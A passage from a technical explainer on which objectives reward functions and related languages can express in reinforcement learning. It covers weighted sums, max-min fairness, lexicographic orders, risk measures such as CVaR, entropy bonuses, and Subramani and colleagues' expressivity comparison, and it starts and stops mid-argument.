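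2. Start from a policy that takes every action with some probability. Small changes to it can move its occupancy measure slightly in any direction that the environment allows.
3. Suppose some direction changed the return under R but left J₁, …, Jₖ alone. A small move that way would produce a policy with the same list and a different return, which contradicts step 1.
4. So the return under R can change only when some Jᵢ does. Expected returns are linear in the occupancy measure, and a linear quantity with this property is a weighted sum of J₁, …, Jₖ, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

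With two clients, only the ratio of the two weights matters. Max-min ranks serving A and serving B equally, so the weights must be equal. Equal weights give the coin toss the same score as serving A, but max-min ranks the coin toss higher, so no reward can express max-min.

The result resembles a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose a group and all its members rank lotteries by expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is. Harsanyi showed that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. He assumed a finite set of outcomes and allowed every lottery over them. In reinforcement learning, the set of trajectories is infinite, and policies can produce only some of the possible distributions over it. Skalse and Abate point out that Harsanyi's theorem can fail under those conditions, so they needed a separate proof.

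How much this matters depends on whether the robot is allowed to randomise. If it is, any mixture of achievable pairs of averages is also achievable. Any pair that the robot can't improve for one client without harming the other is then optimal for some positive weights. For example, the coin toss is optimal for equal weights, though it ties with serving A and serving B. Like the battery price, the weighted sum therefore permits the wanted policy without requiring it. If the robot isn't allowed to randomise, sharing is the fairest choice available, but no positive weights make it optimal.

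### Before or after averaging

The two columns of the clients table that involve a minimum differ only in when the minimum is taken. An outer function takes it after averaging, which gives the smaller average, and an inner function takes it before averaging, which gives the average of the smaller count.

The order also determines whether the robot needs memory. Skalse and Abate's max-min rule takes the minimum of the averages, and for averages a stationary policy is always enough if it may randomise. They remark, though, that the best policy under max-min may depend on the past. In their example, the agent repeatedly chooses between an action that gives one unit of the first reward and one that gives one unit of the second, and they say the right choice may depend on how much of each it has already received. Here are four policies for their example with a discount factor of 0.9.

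| Policy | Averages | Smaller average | Average of the smaller return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 10, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One coin toss at the start, then no change | 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A coin toss at every step | 5, 5 | 5 | about 4.1 |
| Always the reward that is behind | 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |

Tossing a coin at every step is a stationary policy, and no other policy makes the smaller of the two average rewards larger. The remark is right if the agent is not allowed to randomise, or if the owner takes the minimum on each trajectory, because the agent then needs to know which reward is behind. Their theorem doesn't depend on the remark.

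Subramani and colleagues show what an inner or an outer function can express if the designer may choose any function. With an inner function, one reward can express as much as several. The designer can choose rewards and a discount factor so that no two trajectories have the same return. If photographing earns 1, scanning earns 2 and the discount factor is 0.1, a robot that photographs, scans, scans and photographs has a return that begins 1.221, and its actions can be read from the digits in order. A function of the return can then give each trajectory any value the designer likes. The two clients therefore need only one reward, provided that the inner function decodes the digits.

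With an outer function, the number of rewards matters. If the designer has one reward for each transition, the expected returns together give the whole occupancy measure, so an outer function can give any score to any occupancy measure. This takes up to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rewards in a building with four places and four actions. Both constructions show what is possible in principle, but training a robot on a function that depends on the ninth decimal place of a return would be impractical. Subramani and colleagues warn that these results may matter less in practice for this reason.

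A more useful result is that no inner function can express a simple threshold on how often something happens. Suppose the owner wants the robot to follow a certain path at least half the time and doesn't care how much more often it does so. An outer function can express this by scoring 1 if the average is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. An inner function would have to give the path a higher value than the alternatives, and would then always score a policy higher for following the path more often.

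For stationary policies, outer functions of enough rewards can express everything that inner functions can, because the occupancy measure determines the whole distribution over trajectories. This is no longer true if policies can depend on history. For example, the inner minimum distinguishes a policy that tosses a coin once at the start from one that tosses a coin at every step, but outer functions can't because both policies have the same averages.

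### Rankings that no single score can represent

A constrained ranking looks like a two-part rule, but one number can represent it. Adapted from Skalse and Abate, the score is

U(π) = J₁(π) if J₁(π) < c, and J₂(π) − b + c otherwise,

where b is the smallest value that J₂ can take. Policies that miss the limit score less than c, and policies that meet it score at least c and differ by J₂. For the two routes, let J₁ be minus the battery use, let c be −3 and let J₂ be the number of inspections, so that b is 4. The slow route scores −3, the fair coin toss scores 0 and the fast route scores −5.

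Skalse and Abate's printed formula puts policies exactly at the limit in the first case. The best policy is often exactly at the limit, and the formula would give it the lowest score of any policy that meets the limit.

The score also drops from 0 to just below −3 as soon as the probability of the fast route rises above ½. A learner that estimates the average battery use from a limited number of runs can't tell which side of the drop it is on.

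Even this approach does not work for a lexicographic ranking. Suppose the owner ranks policies by their risk of a fall, and by inspections only if the risks are exactly equal. Now suppose some score U represented this ranking.

- At any given level of risk, the number of inspections can vary, so the scores at that level stretch over an interval.
- Intervals for different levels of risk can't overlap, because every policy with a lower risk beats every policy with a higher one.
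- Each interval contains a fraction, so each level of risk would have a fraction of its own.
- Randomised policies can have any risk in a continuous range, and there are more numbers in such a range than there are fractions.

So the score can't exist. Subramani and colleagues use rankings of this kind to show that some orderings of lists of expected returns can't be represented by any function from policies to numbers.

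The proof relies on randomised policies, which provide infinitely many levels of risk. A fixed building allows only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so a large enough weight on safety makes the lexicographically best policy optimal for a weighted sum. The weighted sum then departs from the lexicographic order only among suboptimal policies whose risks are very close, and many owners would prefer its ranking of those policies.

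### Weighted sums and smoother rules in training

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), for example, uses a weight to approximate a priority. It trains search agents, which look up documents to answer questions. Each attempt gets two scores from 0 to 1, one for the answer (the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer) and one for progress in retrieving useful material. The reward is the answer score plus 0.25 times the progress score.

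With this weight, a perfect answer always beats a worthless one, but the bonus can still reverse the order of answers with closer scores. For example, an answer that scores 0.4 with full retrieval progress gets 0.65, more than an answer that scores 0.6 with none. Before training on the combined reward, the researchers tried several weights on 768 groups of five saved attempts. They counted how often each weight reversed the order of two attempts with different answer scores, using 2,617 such pairs. The check takes little compute, and any designer who adds a bonus to a main reward could use it. The bonus also gave the agent something to learn from when all five answers in a group had the same score.

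For rules that are not weighted sums, Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for lexicographic and constrained objectives and sketch a more general one that they did not implement. If the outer function U is smooth, the learner can calculate how fast U rises with each expected return at the current policy, use those rates as weights, take a small step to improve the weighted sum, and then recalculate the weights. At each step it learns from an ordinary reward, but the weights keep changing, much as the battery price does.

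Max-min isn't smooth, so they suggest a softened version,

U = (Σ Jᵢ e^(−αJᵢ)) / (Σ e^(−αJᵢ)),

which approaches the smallest return as α grows. It has a flaw that a designer should know about. With α = 1, averages of 4 and 1 score 1.14, while averages of 3 and 1 score 1.24. The learner can therefore raise its score by serving the better-off client less, without any benefit to the other client. Another standard approximation, −(1/α) log Σ e^(−αJᵢ), doesn't have this problem, because it rises whenever any client's average does.

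### Is one reward enough for intelligence?

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed in "Reward is enough" that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Their reward is a single number at each step, which they argued can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regarded methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases, which would not generalise the way a solution to the general problem would.

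Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a list of rewards is the more general case, since a single reward is a list with one entry. They accept that one reward could produce some abilities, such as acquiring knowledge and imitating others, but doubt that it accounts for social intelligence or for the full use of language, where a speaker may want to persuade someone without losing their trust. They also argue that building a general intelligence around one reward creates unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

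Vamplew and colleagues are right that a weighted sum can't favour certain compromises and that no single number can represent a lexicographic ordering. By the theorem on weighted sums, choosing a different reward wouldn't solve the first problem. But Silver and colleagues made a claim about which abilities would emerge in an agent that maximises reward. Such an agent could develop a sense of fairness because dealing fairly with other agents earns it more reward, even if its reward can't rank every policy by fairness.

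The evidence from biology is also less decisive than Vamplew and colleagues suggest. They point out that animals have many separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and pain, and that even regulating salt involves several signals in the body. They conclude that one reward signal couldn't combine pain, which needs an immediate response, with hunger, which can wait for hours. A single reward could combine them if the state includes the condition of the body, because it can then penalise an injury heavily at once and an empty stomach increasingly over time. They also describe evolution as optimising only reproductive fitness. On that description, optimising a single objective produced creatures that have many, which is rather close to what Silver and colleagues have in mind, although evolution isn't an individual agent that learns.

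Their best practical argument is that keeping objectives separate makes it easier to adapt when goals change. Suppose the robot has learned that both routes are worth 2.5 at a battery price of 1.5, and the price then rises to 2. If it kept separate estimates of inspections and battery use, it can immediately calculate that the fast route is now worth 0 and the slow route 2, whereas if it kept only the combined values, it has to learn again. This advantage remains even when the owner's objective is a weighted sum that one reward could express perfectly.

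*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* interprets the reward hypothesis both as a claim that one reward function can state any problem worth solving and as advice to researchers to concentrate on problems with one objective, because the field will progress fastest that way. Constrained problems count against the claim. They give some support to the advice, because the algorithm that adjusts the penalty on cost is mostly an ordinary single-reward method whose reward changes as the robot learns.

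## Preferences about risk and about varied behaviour

An owner who needs only one reward may still care about more than its average. She may want a minimum chance of success, varied behaviour from the robot or, as in the earlier demand, a steady result instead of a gamble with a higher average. Skalse and Abate compare a guaranteed return of 5 with an even chance of 11 or 0, which averages 5.5.

Designers usually express a preference for the sure 5 in one of two ways. They can maximise the average of a utility f(G) of the return G, where f is concave, so each extra unit of return adds less utility than the one before. Or they can maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction q of outcomes. CVaR equals the ordinary mean when q = 1, and it approaches the worst possible return as q shrinks towards 0.

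| Criterion | Sure 5 | 11 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 5.5 |
| Average of √G | 2.24 | 1.66 |
| Average of 1 − e^(−0.1G) | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| CVaR with q = ½ | 5 | 0 |

The owner still has to choose how cautious to be. With the exponential utility 1 − e^(−αG), the sure 5 wins only if α is above about 0.033. With CVaR it wins only if q is below 11/12. (Skalse and Abate print the exponential utility without the minus sign in the exponent, which would make a higher return worse.)

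### Why a different reward doesn't add caution

Taking the square root of each reward does not have the same effect. Suppose the robot's steps can earn 0, 1 or 3, and the discount factor is 0.5. A robot that earns 1 at every step has a return of 2. A robot that alternates between 0 and 3, starting with 0, also has a return of 1.5 + 0.375 + … = 2. Any function of the return must therefore give the two trajectories the same score. With square-rooted rewards, the first robot still gets 2 but the second gets about 1.15.

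No other choice of rewards does better. The alternating robot puts two thirds of its discounted weight on steps that earn 0 and one third on steps that earn 3. To keep the tie, the new middle reward must equal two thirds of the new lowest reward plus one third of the new highest. The new rewards are then spaced in the same proportions as the old ones, so they can differ only by a shift and a scale factor.

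Skalse and Abate prove the general result. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same way, then

G₁(ξ) = b · G₂(ξ) + a, with b > 0, for every trajectory ξ.

An increasing utility f ranks trajectories exactly as the return G does, so f(G) can be the return of a Markov reward only if f is a straight line, which adds no caution. Markov rewards therefore can't express the exponential utility, the quadratic utility or the family that includes the square root.

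The condition on the discount factor lets trajectories split their discounted weight between two kinds of step in any proportion. Skalse and Abate were unsure whether their theorem needed this condition, but some such condition is necessary. For example, with a discount factor of 0.1, the first step at which two sequences differ always decides which has the higher return. Rewards of 0, 1 and 3 then rank every sequence just as rewards of 0, 1 and 2 do, although neither set is a rescaling of the other. Designers rarely use discount factors below 0.9, so this gap in the theorem hardly matters in practice.

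The phrase "all conceivable trajectories" matters more, because it includes sequences that the building doesn't allow, such as a jump from the stairwell to site A. Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state and the robot receives no reward after the last one. The state then determines how much the robot has collected, so the designer can set the reward at each step to the increase in utility. For the square root, the rewards are 1 for the first inspection, 0.41 for the second and 0.32 for the third. Skalse and Abate don't regard this as a real solution because, as with modal tasks, it needs a detailed map and a new reward for each building.

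The designer can get the same effect in any building by recording the reward collected so far in the state. If there is a discount, the state must also include the step number t, because the final return is the reward already collected plus γᵗ times the return from then on. As with a counter, the extra memory enlarges the state space, and if rewards can take any value, a finite problem becomes a continuous one.

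The theorem also assumes a constant discount. The earlier example of a varying discount, in which each inspection earned 0.095 and multiplied everything later by 0.905, is the exponential utility with α = 0.1. It works because

1 − e^(−α(c + X)) = (1 − e^(−αc)) + e^(−αc) · (1 − e^(−αX)).

The first term is the reward for collecting c now, and e^(−αc) is the discount on the utility of whatever follows. If the discount can vary, a designer can therefore express this one kind of caution without extra memory.

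### Which kinds of caution need no memory

Under the square-root utility, the right choice depends on how many inspections the robot has already made. A robot with none should take the sure 5. A robot with 20 should take the gamble, because √25 = 5 while the average of √31 and √20 is about 5.02. Under the exponential utility, the inspections already made multiply the difference in expected utility between the two options by a positive factor, so they never change the choice.

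In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) study which criteria dynamic programming can optimise exactly in tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discount. Dynamic programming plans backwards from the last step, choosing the best action in each state from what can follow. They prove that, among criteria that change continuously with the distribution of returns, it can exactly optimise only the mean, the exponential utility, and criteria that give the same ranking as one of these.

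The proof uses two requirements that follow from how such an algorithm works. First, the choice in one state can't depend on what would happen in another. This is the independence axiom, and it implies that the criterion must be equivalent to an expected utility. Second, the choice can't depend on the reward already collected, so the utility functions f(x + c) and f(x) must represent the same preferences. They can then differ only by a shift and a positive scale factor, and the only continuous, increasing functions with that property for every c are straight lines and exponentials.

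An algorithm can use the exponential utility by replacing each gamble with the sure amount that is equally good,

−(1/α) log E[e^(−αG)].

For α = 0.1, the even chance of 11 or 0 is worth about 4.06, wherever it occurs. Marthe and colleagues describe a version of Q-learning that computes such values by averaging exponentials of the old estimate and the new sample, then taking the logarithm.

Distributional reinforcement learning tracks the whole distribution of returns, but this doesn't enlarge the class. Some of its algorithms choose actions by a criterion such as CVaR. Marthe and colleagues show that these algorithms can't guarantee the best policy for that criterion, although experiments have found that they sometimes learn faster or reach a higher expected return.

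With discounting, the best policy depends on the time as well as the state, even in the exponential case. Discounting multiplies the return remaining after t steps by γᵗ, so the robot behaves as if α had shrunk to αγᵗ. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the robot takes the sure 5 if it faces the choice at step 10, but takes the gamble if it faces the choice at step 11.

With an exponential utility, the owner's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how much reward the robot has already collected that day. This makes the utility convenient, but the owner should check that it is true of her. If she has a quota of 20 inspections, for example, her attitude changes once the robot has met it, so the robot needs to keep track of its total.

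### Averaging over the worst cases

CVaR has become a standard measure of risk in banking regulation. It is harder to optimise because it breaks the independence axiom. Suppose the owner wants the highest CVaR at the 50% level, which is the average over the worst half of outcomes, and a coin toss at dawn decides the robot's work for the day. On heads, it does an easy round with a guaranteed number of inspections. On tails, it must choose between the sure 5 and the gamble.

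| Easy round | Sure 5 on tails | Gamble on tails | Better choice on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 inspections | 5 | 5.5 | Gamble |
| 8 inspections | 5 | 4 | Sure 5 |

When the easy round yields 20, the worst half consists of all the tails days, so the gamble counts at its mean. When it yields 8, days with 8 inspections replace the days on which the gamble yields 11 in the worst half, and the average of 0 and 8 is 4. The best action on tails therefore depends on what the robot would have found on heads, which an algorithm that plans backwards doesn't take into account.

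One popular method tries to repair this by letting the fraction q change during the day. It relies on a formula for the CVaR of a fixed policy:

CVaR_q(G) = minimum over ζ of Σ ζₛ · CVaR_{qζₛ/pₛ}(G from s).

pₛ is the probability of reaching state s next, and ζₛ is the share of the worst cases that come from s. The shares add up to 1, and none can exceed pₛ/q. With an easy round of 20, all the worst cases come from tails, so the fraction there is ½ × 1/½ = 1, and the formula correctly uses the mean of the gamble. The current fraction becomes part of the state and is easier to handle than a running total, because it always lies between 0 and 1 while a running total could be any size.

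Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed optimising policies this way in 2015, and many researchers adopted the method. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) prove in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the formula correctly evaluates a fixed policy, but that the method can fail to find the best policy, however finely it divides the range of q.

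The method does two steps in the wrong order. It should fix the robot's action first and then take the minimum over the possible shares for that action. Instead, it finds the best action for each possible set of shares and then takes the minimum, as if the robot could see the shares before choosing. In the example with 8 inspections, the minimum falls where tails days have a share of 11/12, and both actions appear to be worth 5 × 11/12 + 8 × 1/12 = 5.25. The sure 5 actually gives a CVaR of 5, the gamble gives 4, and no randomised choice beats 5. Because the two actions tie in the method's calculation, it may return the gamble.

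*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025), a later analysis, traces the failure to this kind of discrepancy. It defines the "CVaR evaluation gap" as the difference between the value the method assigns to a policy and the policy's true CVaR. Such a method may overstate the CVaR, so a designer who uses one should estimate the finished policy's CVaR from fresh runs.

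A reliable alternative uses a different formula for CVaR:

CVaR_q(G) = maximum over z of { z − (1/q) · E[max(z − G, 0)] }.

For a fixed target z, we need only minimise the average shortfall below z, which is the negative of an ordinary utility of the return. The robot records its total so far, the algorithm solves the problem for each of many targets, and the designer keeps the best result. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott proposed this kind of method in 2011, and Hau and colleagues confirm that their own criticism doesn't affect it. According to Marthe and colleagues, it still takes much more computation.

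Changing q during the run does work for value at risk, the level that the return falls below with probability at most q. Hau and colleagues give a correct method for optimising it. This doesn't contradict the result of Marthe and colleagues, who rule out planning for one fixed quantile without adding anything to the state. But value at risk doesn't measure how bad the worst cases are, so it is a poor criterion for preventing rare disasters. At q = 0.1, a robot with a 5 per cent chance of falling down the stairwell can score as well as one that never falls.

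Evaluating a policy is easier than finding the best one. For a fixed policy, distributional methods can summarise the returns by N representative values and use them to approximate the CVaR at level q. Marthe and colleagues prove that the error is at most H²Δ/(2qN) for a run of H steps whose rewards span a range Δ. In their test, with 70 steps, rewards of 0 or 1 and 1,000 values, the bound for q = ¼ is 9.8 on a return of up to 70. The actual errors were smaller but grew with run length in the same way.

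### When more success is no better

Suppose a client pays a fixed fee as long as the robot reaches A with probability at least one half, and the owner gains nothing from a higher probability. An outer function can express such a threshold, as in the earlier example of the path, but no utility on trajectories can. Subramani and colleagues give a short proof of the impossibility:

- The robot that always reaches A must rank above the one that never does, so trajectories that reach A must have a higher utility, u, than those that don't, v.
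- A robot that reaches A half the time must tie with the one that always does, so ½u + ½v = u.
- The second condition gives u = v, which contradicts the first.

Memory doesn't help, since u and v could already depend on the whole trajectory.

The client can't observe a probability, though. If the contract requires success on at least 15 mornings out of 30, the designer can treat the month as one long trajectory and express the demand exactly with a utility of 1 for meeting the target and 0 for missing it. A higher chance of success each morning is then better. A robot that reaches A with probability 0.5 each morning, independently of the other mornings, meets the target 57 per cent of the time, and one with probability 0.7 meets it more than 99 per cent of the time. Before giving up on an ordinary utility, the designer should find out whether the client means a probability or a count.

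### Rewarding or penalising randomness

At every step, a regularised objective adds a bonus or penalty that depends on the robot's action probabilities. This is usually a bonus for entropy, −Σ p log p, which is 0 when the robot always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely.

Subramani and colleagues consider two actions that lead to different places but earn the same return. A coin toss between them ranks below either action if entropy is penalised, and above both if it is rewarded. Both rankings break the independence axiom, so an expected utility can't produce either. With an entropy bonus and no other reward, the designer can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

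An outer function of a single expected return can't reproduce every preference of this kind either. Suppose the owner wants the robot to use as few different actions as possible, and there are three to choose from. If all three earn different rewards, some mixture of them has the same expected return as always taking the middle one. If two earn the same reward, a coin toss between them has the same expected return as always taking either one. In both cases, Subramani and colleagues point out, the function gives the same value to two policies that the owner wants to separate.

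Most designers add an entropy bonus to make the robot explore during training, not because the owner wants it to act randomly, but the bonus also changes the objective. If two routes are worth 5 and 4 and the bonus has weight 1, the best policy chooses them in proportion to e⁵ and e⁴, or 73 and 27 per cent of the time. Its average reward is 4.73, compared with 5 for always taking the better route.

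The effect is more serious where one action is dangerous. If the robot chooses once between staying safe, worth 0, and entering the stairwell, worth −5, the same bonus makes it enter about 0.7 per cent of the time. A larger penalty reduces that probability, but no finite penalty brings it to zero, so a robot that faces the choice at every step will eventually fall. If the bonus is wanted only for training, the designer should remove it, or reduce it to almost nothing, before the robot is put into use.

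### Varied behaviour over many runs and in one

An entropy bonus on actions doesn't ensure that the robot visits different places. If two buttons open the same door, the robot can earn the bonus by choosing between them at random and never go anywhere else. To encourage variety in places, the designer can instead score the occupancy measure, for example by the entropy of how the robot's time is distributed across states.

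Convex reinforcement learning covers objectives of this kind. It is named for minimising a convex function of the occupancy measure, which is the same as maximising a concave one. As with a budget, no fixed rewards for being at A and B can make splitting the robot's time evenly between them the only optimal choice.

A changing reward can lead the robot to split its time evenly between two sites. Zahavy and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the reward. When the objective is to maximise entropy, a suitable reward for each site is −log of the share of time the robot has spent there. If the shares are 90 and 10 per cent, the rewards are 0.11 and 2.30, so the robot earns more at the site it has visited less. At an even split, both rewards are 0.69.

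This approach scores the average over many runs, which may hide what happens in each run. Suppose the robot makes two trips a day from the dock, each to A or B. The table gives the entropy of its visits in bits, so an even split scores 1.

| Policy | Entropy of the average split | Average of each day's entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin at dawn and make both trips to that site | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin before each trip | 1 | 0.5 |
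| Go to A first, then B | 1 | 1 |

All three policies visit each site half the time on average, so the convex objective ranks them equally, but only the last visits both sites every day. That policy also needs memory, because the robot starts both trips from the dock. The two columns differ in the same way as outer and inner functions. For an ordinary reward they would agree, because expected return is linear.

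In *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Mutti, De Santi and colleagues object that researchers usually optimise the many-run objective even though a real agent gets only a limited number of runs. They show that the resulting policy can perform significantly worse on those runs.

Either objective can be right. A team that pools data from thousands of simulated runs cares about the average split, so the robot that tosses one coin at dawn works well for that team. An owner who sends one robot on a single run to map a building needs variety within that run. She can state this as a utility on trajectories. If the state also records the visits so far, an ordinary reward is enough, but the state space grows with every place the robot has to remember.

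## Which language can express what another cannot

Each language discussed so far cannot express some task. Subramani and colleagues compared seventeen languages. For every ordered pair, they prove whether the first language can express every policy ordering that the second can. Three groups each contain three equally expressive languages, so the seventeen languages form eleven classes of expressiveness.

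### The map from bottom to top

One language contains another if it can express everything the other can. Subramani and colleagues draw these relationships as a diagram with arrows from stronger languages to weaker ones.

- At the bottom are Markov rewards, LTL and limit-average reward. None of these three contains another.
- Reward machines, regularised objectives and outer functions of one expected return each contain Markov rewards and nothing else on the map. Each turns into a Markov reward when the designer switches off the extra part, by using a machine with one state, a penalty with weight zero or a function that returns its input unchanged.
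- Trajectory utilities give any number to each trajectory and rank policies by the average. They contain Markov rewards, reward machines, LTL and limit-average reward, because all of these amount to scoring each trajectory and averaging. Inner functions of one or several returns are equally expressive.
- Outer functions of several expected returns contain everything above in this list. For stationary policies, they are as expressive as any score based on the occupancy measure or on the distribution over trajectories.
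- Two stronger languages do not contain each other. One ranks lists of expected returns in any order, including lexicographic orders that no score can represent. The other gives any number to each policy, so it can separate policies that differ only in a state the robot never reaches. The cleaning robot had two of these, which both stay in the Hall forever but would behave differently in the Dock.
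- At the top, the designer writes out the ranking of all policies directly. This expresses everything by definition, but it requires her to have ranked infinitely many policies already.

When there are finitely many trajectories, trajectory utilities represent exactly the preferences that satisfy the four utility axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. All seventeen languages produce complete and transitive rankings, so if one of them ranks distributions over trajectories in a way that no trajectory utility can, that ranking must break continuity or independence. Subramani and colleagues ask whether there is much to gain from languages more expressive than trajectory utilities. An owner who wants to limit expected battery use does gain from one, unless she decides that she actually meant a daily limit.

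They also suspect that nobody can, in general, efficiently optimise objectives written in the most expressive languages. They haven't proved this, since their comparison doesn't measure how hard each language is to learn from.

### Five languages that do not contain one another

The headline result concerns reward machines, LTL, limit-average reward, regularised objectives and outer functions of one expected return. For any two of these five, each can express an ordering that the other cannot. The proofs use a small number of witness tasks, most of which have appeared already:

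- *Either-or*: photograph one site and scan the other.
- *Jump*: rank a robot that never enters the stairwell above every robot that enters with some fixed probability per step, and let the others tie.
- *Three ranks*: put three deterministic policies in strict order.
- *Detour*: prefer going to B by way of A to going straight there, when the robot then stays at B forever.
- *Threshold*: succeed at least half the time, with no credit for doing better.
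- *Few actions*: use as few different actions as possible.
- *All three*: take each of three actions at some time.
- *Regular route*: care which corridor the robot takes only if it keeps using it.
- *Last job*: ignore what the robot does before it leaves the dock, if it ever leaves.

In the table, the language at the left cannot express the task in the cell, and the language at the top can.

| Cannot | Reward machine can | LTL can | Limit average can | Regularised can | Outer function of one return can |
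|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Either-or | Either-or | Jump | Few actions | Either-or |
| Reward machine | – | Jump | Jump | Few actions | Threshold |
| LTL | Three ranks | – | Three ranks | Few actions | Threshold |
| Limit average | Detour | Detour | – | Few actions | Threshold |
| Regularised | Either-or | Either-or | Regular route | – | Either-or |
| Outer function of one return | All three | All three | Last job | Few actions | – |
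| Trajectory utility | Contained | Contained | Contained | Few actions | Threshold |

Most rows can each be traced to one weakness in one of the languages. A reward machine's expected return changes continuously with the policy, a temporal logic formula can only be true or false of a trajectory, and a long-run average ignores anything that happens finitely often. A regularised objective scores the robot's choice in each state separately and adds up the scores. An outer function depends on the policy only through one number.

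The regular route task shows why adding up separate scores is limiting. Suppose a quiet corridor and a noisy one lead from the dock to A, and the robot is equally likely to start at the dock or at A. At A it can stay or return to the dock. The owner most wants the robot to stay at A, and if it does, she doesn't mind one noisy trip to get there. If the robot shuttles forever, she prefers that it use the quiet corridor. With rewards of 2 for staying, 1 for taking the quiet corridor and 0 for everything else, the long-run average is 2 for a robot that stays, whichever corridor it uses, 0.5 for one that shuttles through the quiet corridor and 0 for one that shuttles through the noisy corridor.

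A regularised objective gives each corridor one number, the reward for using it minus the penalty for always choosing it. The tie between the two robots that stay requires these numbers to be equal, while the preference between the two shuttles requires them to differ. (A reward machine can manage this task by charging for noise only from the second trip onwards.)

Outer functions cannot express the last job task. Suppose the robot can either idle in the dock in one of three ways or leave for A and stay there. The owner ranks the three ways of idling in strict order and prefers leaving to all of them. A robot with any fixed chance of leaving at each step eventually leaves, so all such robots have the same long-run average. Let x be the discounted expected return of leaving at once. As the chance of leaving falls from 1 to 0, the expected return moves continuously from x to the return of pure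 idling. The outer function must give the same score for every chance above 0 and a lower score at 0.

Three ways of idling give three such endpoints, and at least two lie on the same side of x. The path to the farther endpoint passes through the nearer one, so the function would have to give the same number two different scores. If two endpoints coincide, or one equals x, the function produces a tie that the owner doesn't want.

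### Taking each of three actions

The "all three" task needs an environment with only one state. At each step, a robot at a fixed post can photograph, scan or record sound, and its owner wants it to do each at least once. In LTL, this is "eventually photograph, and eventually scan, and eventually record". A stationary policy eventually takes every action to which it gives positive probability, so it satisfies the formula with probability 1 if all three probabilities are positive and with probability 0 otherwise.

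No function of a single expected return can reproduce this ranking. Suppose the rewards are 0 for photographing, 1 for scanning and 3 for recording, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Policy | Photograph | Scan | Record | Expected return | Satisfies the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always scan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | no |
| Never scan | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 10 | no |
| Use all three | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 10 | yes |

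A function that receives only the number 10 must score these policies equally. Other rewards lead to the same problem. If the three rewards differ, one lies between the other two, and some mixture of the outer two has an average equal to the middle reward. If two rewards are equal, the robot can shift all the probability from one of those actions to the other without changing its return.

A reward machine can make the distinction by tracking which actions the robot has taken and giving a reward of 1 when the robot first completes the set. Only policies that use all three actions receive any reward. The machine also ranks the successful policies by speed, so its ranking differs from the formula's, but the argument against outer functions still applies.

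The task needs three actions because one expected return is enough for two. With a reward of 1 for photographing and 0 for scanning, a function can give a high score to every expected return strictly between the minimum and maximum. Similarly, k expected returns are enough for k + 1 actions but not for k + 2. With k + 2 actions, the robot can always shift probability among them without changing any of the k expected returns, until one action's probability reaches zero.

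Subramani and colleagues prove the five-way result one pair at a time, so it doesn't immediately follow that LTL can express a single task that none of the other four can. The task at the fixed post isn't an example, because it has only one state and a regularised objective can penalise any policy that gives some action a probability of zero.

A second site is enough to fix this. Let the robot alternate between A and B, with the same three actions available at each.

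| At A | At B | Uses all three |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or scan, by coin toss | Record | yes |
| Photograph or scan, by coin toss | Photograph | no |
| Photograph | Record | no |
| Photograph | Photograph | no |

A regularised objective adds a score for A to a score for B. The last two policies must have the same total score, so recording at B must score the same as photographing there. But the first policy must score higher than the second, so recording at B must also score more than photographing there, which is a contradiction.

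The remaining three languages also fail. In this building, the values that reward machines and limit-average rewards assign change continuously with the policy, so if all the successful policies get the same value, the unsuccessful ones get it too. For outer functions, we need only consider policies that use the same probabilities at both sites, and the single-state argument then applies again.

### Equivalences that depend on unlimited precision

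If every trajectory has a different return, an inner function of that single return can match any trajectory utility. This was the case in the earlier example, where the digits of the return recorded the robot's actions.

To ensure this in an environment with n transitions, the designer can give them rewards of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1, with a discount factor below 1/n. Suppose two trajectories first differ at step s. That step changes the return by at least γˢ. Later steps can offset at most

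γˢ · γ(n − 1)/(1 − γ),

which is less than γˢ whenever γ is below 1/n. The returns therefore always differ.

A building with four places and four actions has up to 64 transitions, so the discount factor must be below 1/64. Each step then takes up about six binary digits of the return. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 binary digits of precision, so it can hold only about the first eight steps. At one step per second, the objective would depend only on the robot's first eight seconds or so.

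The other main equivalence relies on the construction with one reward for each transition, which lets an outer function use the whole occupancy measure.

If a policy is stationary, we can also compute its action probabilities from its occupancy measure. For example, Hesitate had 0.91 discounted visits for staying in the Hall and 0.91 for going, so it must choose each with probability ½. Repeating this for every state the robot visits gives the policy in those states, which determines the distribution over trajectories. The third equivalence follows by the same steps, with orderings instead of scores.

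Subramani and colleagues use more rewards than necessary. One reward for each pair of state and action is enough, because the environment fixes how often each action leads to each next state. This reduces the number of rewards from 64 to 16 in the small building, and from 4 million to 4,000 in a building with 1,000 places. A designer would still have to choose a sensible function of 4,000 numbers, and the learner would have to estimate them all.

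Practical languages would need restrictions. Subramani and colleagues suggest limiting the precision of the numbers, capping the number of rewards or requiring the functions to be continuous, increasing or computable. They leave the consequences to later work, but some are easy to derive:

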